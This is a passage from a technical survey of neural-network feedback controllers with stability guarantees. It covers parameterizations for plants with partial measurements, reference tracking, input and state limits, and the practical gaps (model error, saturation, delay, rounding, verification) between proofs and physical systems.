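Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, extend the method to plants with incomplete measurements. Let G be the map from the whole control sequence to the output sequence. With a disturbance d at the plant's input and noise v at its output, the measurement is y = G(u + d) + v. The controller cannot restart its copy from the measured state at each step, so it runs the copy on its own commands:

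ω = y − G(u) = G(u + d) − G(u) + v, u = Q(ω).

In a linear plant, u cancels. In a nonlinear plant it does not, but if G has a Lipschitz bound γ_G, then

‖ω‖ ≤ γ_G‖d‖ + ‖v‖

for every control signal. Any ℓp-stable Q therefore keeps the loop stable, provided the plant is Lipschitz as well as ℓp-stable. Conversely, take any stabilizing controller and let Q be the map from measurement noise to control signal in its loop. Without input disturbances ω equals v, so this Q reproduces the controller.

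The previous section's counterexample has this structure, and its loop is ℓ∞-stable but not contracting. Galimberti and colleagues show how to obtain stronger guarantees if the controller can measure the disturbance d or reconstruct it one step later. The designer then directly chooses the map from disturbances to commands. If this map and the plant are both Lipschitz, or both exponentially stable, the loop is too.

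Model errors matter more without state measurements, because the copy is never corrected and its errors accumulate. The limit on the gain of Q is now 1 divided by the gain of the difference between the real plant and the model. If the true coefficient is 0.6 and the modelled one is 0.5, the limit is 2, as in the previous section, compared with 2.9 when the controller measures the state. A wrong initial state also counts as a model error, but it is harmless if its effect on the output fades for every control sequence.

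The paper describes a version with an added base controller as suitable for unstable plants. But its theorem assumes that G is Lipschitz, and the design needs this. For the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, any disturbance creates a gap between the plant and its copy that doubles at every step, even if the base controller stabilizes the plant. The designer must therefore combine an unstable plant with its base controller into one stable system before copying it. The observers in the previous section avoid this problem by using measurements to correct their estimates.

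| Q reads | Sensors measure | What must be stable beforehand | Guarantee for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed disturbance | whole state | plant with any base controller: ℓp-stable | ℓp-stable |
| Output error of a plant copy | output | plant with any base controller: ℓp-stable and Lipschitz | ℓp-stable |
| Innovations, nonlinear plant | whole state, no noise | loop with base controller: contracting and Lipschitz | contracting and Lipschitz |
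| Innovations, nonlinear plant | output | the same, plus a contracting, Lipschitz and correct observer | contracting up to a tube |

In the first two rows Q can be any ℓp-stable operator, whereas in the last two it must be contracting and Lipschitz.

### Following a reference

A controller trained for one target has to be retrained for another. Kirsch, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks*, therefore let Q read the reference r as well. A reference need not fade, so neither would the output of an ordinary Q that reads it. They use a product,

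Q(w, r) = Q₁(w) · Q₂(w, r),

where Q₁ is an ℓp-stable REN and Q₂ is a feedforward network with bounded output. The product fades whenever the output of Q₁ does. In their simulations, the base controller uses integral action to remove any lasting error, and Q temporarily shifts the target it receives. The shift can steer a robot around an obstacle and then disappear.

After training on many targets, the controller guided two robots through a corridor without hitting the obstacles. The original method, which was trained on a single pair of targets and had no way of reading new ones, hit the obstacles when the targets changed. On a course with several gaps, the robots using the new controller did not collide with each other in 500 test scenarios. Kirsch and colleagues give no such count for collisions with obstacles.

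They also state that tracking survives model errors if the incremental gain of Q is small enough, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that Q outputs zero when the real plant tracks perfectly, but if the model is wrong, ŵ may not be zero then. Suppose a steady wind adds a constant force that the model lacks. This model error is the same in every state, so its incremental gain is zero and the condition permits any finite gain for Q. But ŵ settles at a nonzero constant, so Q can permanently shift the target, and the robot then stops beside the original target, which the integral controller alone would have reached. A filter that removes constant signals before they enter Q would prevent this.

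### Limits on inputs and states

Penalties in the cost function discourage violations of a limit but cannot rule them out. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues, 2025) proves that limits on inputs and outputs hold at all times for plants modelled by a class of recurrent networks. The method solves a series of LMIs to find a linear base controller and an ellipsoid around the desired rest point. The controller clips the output of Q to a chosen box. For any learned signal in this box and any disturbance of limited size, a state that starts in the ellipsoid stays there, and all the limits hold inside it. Clipping never enlarges a signal, so it preserves ℓp-stability.

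A larger box gives Q more freedom but generally shrinks the ellipsoid and therefore the set of permitted starting points. The guarantee also applies to the network model, whose state may not correspond to anything sensors measure.

Ravasio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated process in which an alkaline flow controls the pH. Their training objective penalized errors in hydrogen-ion concentration, which penalizes acidic errors more heavily than alkaline ones. Compared with training on an ordinary tracking objective, this reduced acidic deviations by 7.9% on average over 20 runs, and the input stayed within its limits.

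*Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues, 2025) handles convex limits on states and inputs during training and leaves the controller's structure unchanged. It uses ADMM, the splitting method that Pauli and colleagues applied to Lipschitz bounds in 2020. Gradient descent adjusts Q, a projection moves copies of the simulated trajectories inside the limits, and further updates push the two sets of trajectories to match. The loop is stable at every iteration because Q is always stable. The limits hold only if the two sets match, and then only on the sampled training trajectories. Giacomelli and colleagues state that convergence, and hence constraint satisfaction, is not yet guaranteed. In their simulations, the method produced fewer violations than adding penalties to the cost function did, but the resulting controllers were more conservative.

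## What the guarantees mean for a physical system

The property built into a REN or an R2DN holds for every parameter value, so training can't break it. To guarantee the same property for a machine with such a network in its controller, the designer also has to justify several assumptions about everything outside the network.

| Link | Assumption in the proof | Typical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | exact weights and arithmetic, fully solved equilibrium layer | rounding, a solver that stops early |
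| Plant | exact model, or a proven bound on its error | wear, changing loads, play in the gears |
| Base controller | stabilizes the real plant wherever it operates | design for a single operating point |
| Observer | follows the true state when there are no disturbances | remaining error of a learned observer |
| Disturbances | fading or bounded, depending on the theorem | steady wind where the theorem needs a fading signal |
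| Actuators and timing | commands act in full and on time | saturation, delay |

The third link can take deliberate work to establish. Barbara and colleagues wanted the loop for the cart and pole to stay stable over the whole range of possible masses, so they designed the base controller's observer for much stronger noise than the simulation contained.

### An underestimated gain

The small-gain condition requires an upper bound on the plant's gain, but a test gives only a lower bound, because an untried input may excite the plant more. For example, the plant x⁺ = 0.99x + u has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Holding the input constant for 100 steps gives a measured gain of about 41, and even the worst-case input of that length gives less than 50.

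A designer who mistakes 41 for the true gain may allow the controller a gain of 0.02, since 41 · 0.02 = 0.82, which is below 1. The true product is 2, and the controller u = 0.02x turns the plant into x⁺ = 1.01x, which is unstable.

Zakwan and colleagues warn that gain estimates from finite simulations are typically lower bounds, which are not enough for a certificate. For stable linear plants, one can compute the gain exactly. For their simulated wheeled robots, they solved an SDP, obtained a gain of 18.573 and gave the controller a bound of 1/18.571. The product of the two is 1.0001, just over the limit, but a slightly smaller bound would fix that.

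A more serious problem is that the robot model, as printed, has no finite ℓ2 gain. Each new position is the old one plus a displacement proportional to the commanded speed, so one brief command moves the robot permanently. The input then has finite energy but the output has infinite energy. The small-gain theorem requires finite gains, so it does not apply to this model. The figure of 18.573 may belong to a different system, such as a robot with a base controller.

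### Stable but unsafe

Four of these robots reached their goals in simulation without colliding. Only the training loss discouraged collisions, by penalizing pairs of robots for coming closer than 0.185 m. Under the stability theorem, robots could still exceed the force limit, come to rest in the wrong place, or collide when started from new positions.

A barrier function addresses the path as well as its end. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly where the state is safe, and the controller must ensure

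h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − c) h(x), with 0 < c ≤ 1.

A state that starts safe therefore stays safe. For a robot with x⁺ = x + u and a wall at x = 1, h can be 1 − x. The condition becomes u ≤ c(1 − x), so with c = 0.2 the robot may move at most 0.1 towards the wall from x = 0.5. If a disturbance adds up to 0.01 per step, h can fall to −0.01/0.2 = −0.05, which puts the robot 0.05 past the wall. The designer therefore has to place the wall in the calculation 0.05 closer to the robot than the real one.

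A safety filter applies such a condition while the machine runs, by replacing each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. This can undermine the stability proof, because the filter reads the state and so creates a feedback path around the learned part. The filter may also have to push the robot away from a wall when the learned part commands nothing. The designer must therefore prove stability again with the filter included.

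Reachability analysis instead computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach. If x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with x₀ between −1 and 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1, the state lies within ±0.6 after one step and within ±0.4 after two, and the range shrinks towards ±0.2. A Lipschitz bound γ helps with this calculation because, if the controller's input lies within r of a known value, its output lies within γr of the output for that value. With several state variables, the analysis usually has to replace each set with a simpler, larger one, and the excess can accumulate from step to step.

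Giacomelli and colleagues list other options, each with drawbacks. Reference governors (which modify the target the controller receives) and predictive safety filters add another layer to the controller and often need optimization at run time. Projection layers handle input limits well, but state limits also involve the plant's dynamics, and for a nonlinear plant the projection may not be convex. Barrier functions are hard to find for general nonlinear systems, and simplified ones can make the controller overly cautious.

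### When a bound is too large

The observer error bound behind d-tube contraction multiplies the largest disturbance by β√(γ² + 1)/(1 − α). With β = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.95, this factor is about 57, so a disturbance of 1 cm per step allows an estimation error of up to about 57 cm. If the robot passes obstacles at a distance of 20 cm, the bound is useful only for disturbances below about 3.5 mm, even before counting the controller's reaction to the error. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

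An ℓ2 gain constrains peaks even less. Suppose the gain is 2 and a constant disturbance of 0.1 acts for 10,000 steps. The disturbance has ℓ2 norm 0.1 · √10,000 = 10, so the state's ℓ2 norm over those steps is at most 20, plus a term for the initial state. This bound allows the state to reach a size of 20 at a single step.

### Saturation, delay and sampling

No controller can stabilize an unstable plant globally if its actuator is too weak far from the rest point. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, use a plant whose second state obeys

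x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u),

where sat clips the command to between −1 and 1. At x₂ = 2, full opposing force gives 1.05 · 2 − 0.1 = 2, which only holds the state in place. Beyond that point it grows whatever the controller does.

Saturation also disturbs the cancellation in the Youla parameterization. If the observer receives the command u while the plant receives sat(u), the error in a linear loop obeys

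e⁺ = (A − LC)e + B(sat(u) − u) + w − Lv.

The command now adds a term to the innovations. Giving the observer the clipped command removes that term. But clipping may still weaken the base controller, so an unstable plant keeps at most a local guarantee.

Delay has a similar effect. The controller u = −1.2x stabilizes x⁺ = 0.5x + u by multiplying the state by −0.7 at each step. If the command arrives one step late, the state oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 10% per step. A small-gain certificate would remain valid, since a constant delay doesn't change a system's gain, but it would permit only controller gains below 0.5. In a Youla controller, the observer's model has to include the delay, for example by storing commands that have not yet taken effect.

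Sampling also adds a modelling error. Barbara and colleagues replaced their continuous-time plants with forward-Euler approximations using time steps of 10 to 50 milliseconds. For an unstable mode that grows like eᵗ, with t in seconds, a 20-millisecond Euler step multiplies the mode by 1.02, while the true factor is 1.0202. With a half-second step, the Euler factor is 1.5 and the true factor is 1.65. The guarantee also applies only at the sampling times.

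The controller must also finish its calculation within each sampling period. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Inverter Control* (2024), a network that adjusts an inverter's gains had to run at 24 kHz, or once every 42 microseconds. The network did not yet fit the microcontroller's limits, so the hardware test used fixed gains found by reinforcement learning. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) discusses a less demanding case, a power converter controlled at 10 kHz by an 80 MHz microcontroller, which leaves 8,000 clock cycles per decision. An acyclic REN with 10 states and 20 neurons needs about 700 multiplications for its internal update, so a small REN might fit within those 8,000 cycles.

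### Rounding and unfinished solvers

Rounding the weights can destroy contraction. If an 8-bit format stores numbers in steps of 1/64, a state coefficient of 0.995 becomes 1, and the effect of the initial state never dies out. The designer can check for this without an SDP solver by substituting the rounded weights into the contraction inequality, along with the P and Λ from training. If the matrix in the inequality is still positive definite, the guarantee still holds.

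Rounding errors in the calculation act like small disturbances. If they shift the state by at most δ per step, contraction limits their accumulated effect to βδ/(1 − α). With β = 1, α = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, this limit is 0.01.

If an equilibrium solver stops early, the network no longer strictly satisfies its Lipschitz bound. Suppose the solver leaves an error of up to 0.01 in the vector of neuron outputs, and the output matrix has spectral norm 1. Two inputs that differ by 0.0001 can then give outputs 0.02 apart through solver error alone, an apparent gain of 200. A single layer still satisfies |Δy| ≤ γ|Δu| + 0.02, which is informative for large input changes but not for tiny ones. Acyclic RENs avoid this problem because they don't need a solver.

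### Checking the trained loop

After training, engineers can check the loop with its real actuator limits and look for a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the loop converges to its rest point. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers* does this for a piecewise linear network and a linearized converter model, and shows that the loop is stable. It uses mixed-integer programming, which combines continuous unknowns with yes-or-no choices. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) uses LMIs to find an ellipsoid of safe starting states for loops with recurrent networks.

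Detailleur and colleagues extend a more exact method to RENs. It requires a plant with polynomial dynamics and proceeds as follows:

1. Combine the states of the plant and the REN into one vector x, and treat the neuron outputs as additional variables.
2. Describe every neuron by polynomial conditions. For a ReLU with input v and output w, these are w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0.
3. Search for a non-negative function V, polynomial in the states and neuron outputs, that falls by at least |x|² at each step wherever the conditions hold.
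4. Require the inequality in step 3 to follow from a sum of squared polynomials and multiples of the conditions. This turns the search into an SDP.

The conditions in step 2 describe the ReLU exactly, while the slope inequality also allows other functions. For example, the conditions imply that 0.9σ(x) − 0.9σ(−x) equals 0.9x, which the REN's contraction test does not capture. Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so the method can only enclose its graph. Detailleur and colleagues therefore propose replacing tanh with cx/√(1 + c²x²), which has a similar shape and can be described exactly.

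A local check can pass even when the system is unstable. For the unstable system x⁺ = 2x, the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 falls by more than x² at every step that starts from a nonzero x between −½ and ½. It falls because V has a peak at zero and the state is moving away from zero. Detailleur and colleagues exclude such cases either by allowing only functions with a minimum at the rest point or by proving that the state never leaves the region. Their algorithm for the second option starts with a small region from a linear analysis and enlarges it by solving a sequence of SDPs.

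They tested this algorithm on the saturated plant above. The controller was a feedforward ReLU network with two layers of five neurons, trained on 62,500 decisions of a model predictive controller. Two more neurons limit its output. After seven rounds, the certified region was smaller than the set of states the original controller could handle, but it included some states outside that set.

The REN example was a mass on a spring with a damper and a bounded control force. Its simulation used implicit Euler, so the next state appears on both sides of the equation, and a REN with five units can represent the whole loop. The method found a certificate of global stability. The theory also covers RENs with internal state, but neither example includes one.

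The solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁶ leaves a small gap in the proof. The printed V for the spring example has linear terms with coefficients around 10⁻⁷, so its minimum is not exactly at the rest point. The discrepancy is physically negligible, but a strict proof would require removing those terms and rechecking the inequalities in exact arithmetic.

Failing to find a stability proof doesn't mean that the loop is unstable. Deciding stability is NP-hard even with a single neuron, as Detailleur and colleagues note, so practical methods will sometimes be inconclusive. A direct parameterization avoids repeated training and checking, and a later check can still certify a region of attraction under the real actuator limits.

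### Trials on hardware

A successful trial shows only that a controller worked under the conditions and for the duration tested. In *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025), an unconstrained neural controller for a simulated circuit performed better on the control objective than one with a stability guarantee over the trajectory lengths used for training and testing, but it failed to stabilize the circuit.

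The most detailed robot trial here used a feedforward network instead of a REN. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) controlled a two-wheeled balancing robot 14 cm tall. The network ran every 10 milliseconds and imitated a robust model predictive controller that was too slow for the onboard computer. A 2-volt limit on the motors ruled out global stability, so the team certified a region of attraction.

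The stability proof covers a model in which the robot moves in a plane, its wheels never slip and its gears have no play. In experiments on the real robot, whose gears do have play, the network kept it balanced and outperformed a standard linear controller, both at holding a position and at following a reference.

For RENs, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stable Recurrent Equilibrium Network-Based Controller for Proton Exchange Membrane Fuel Cell*, combined a stability proof based on the Youla parameterization with tests on a digital signal processor and in a hardware-in-the-loop setup. Such a setup typically runs real control hardware against a real-time simulation of the plant, so it tests computing time and signal handling but can't reveal how a real fuel cell differs from the simulated one. The usual Youla argument depends on a model, because the observer needs one to compute the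 innovations, although Liu and colleagues describe the regulation as model-independent.

Researchers have also compared the REN charge estimators for batteries with experimental data, but an estimator that only reports a value cannot destabilize the battery. Its errors can affect stability once a controller uses its estimates.
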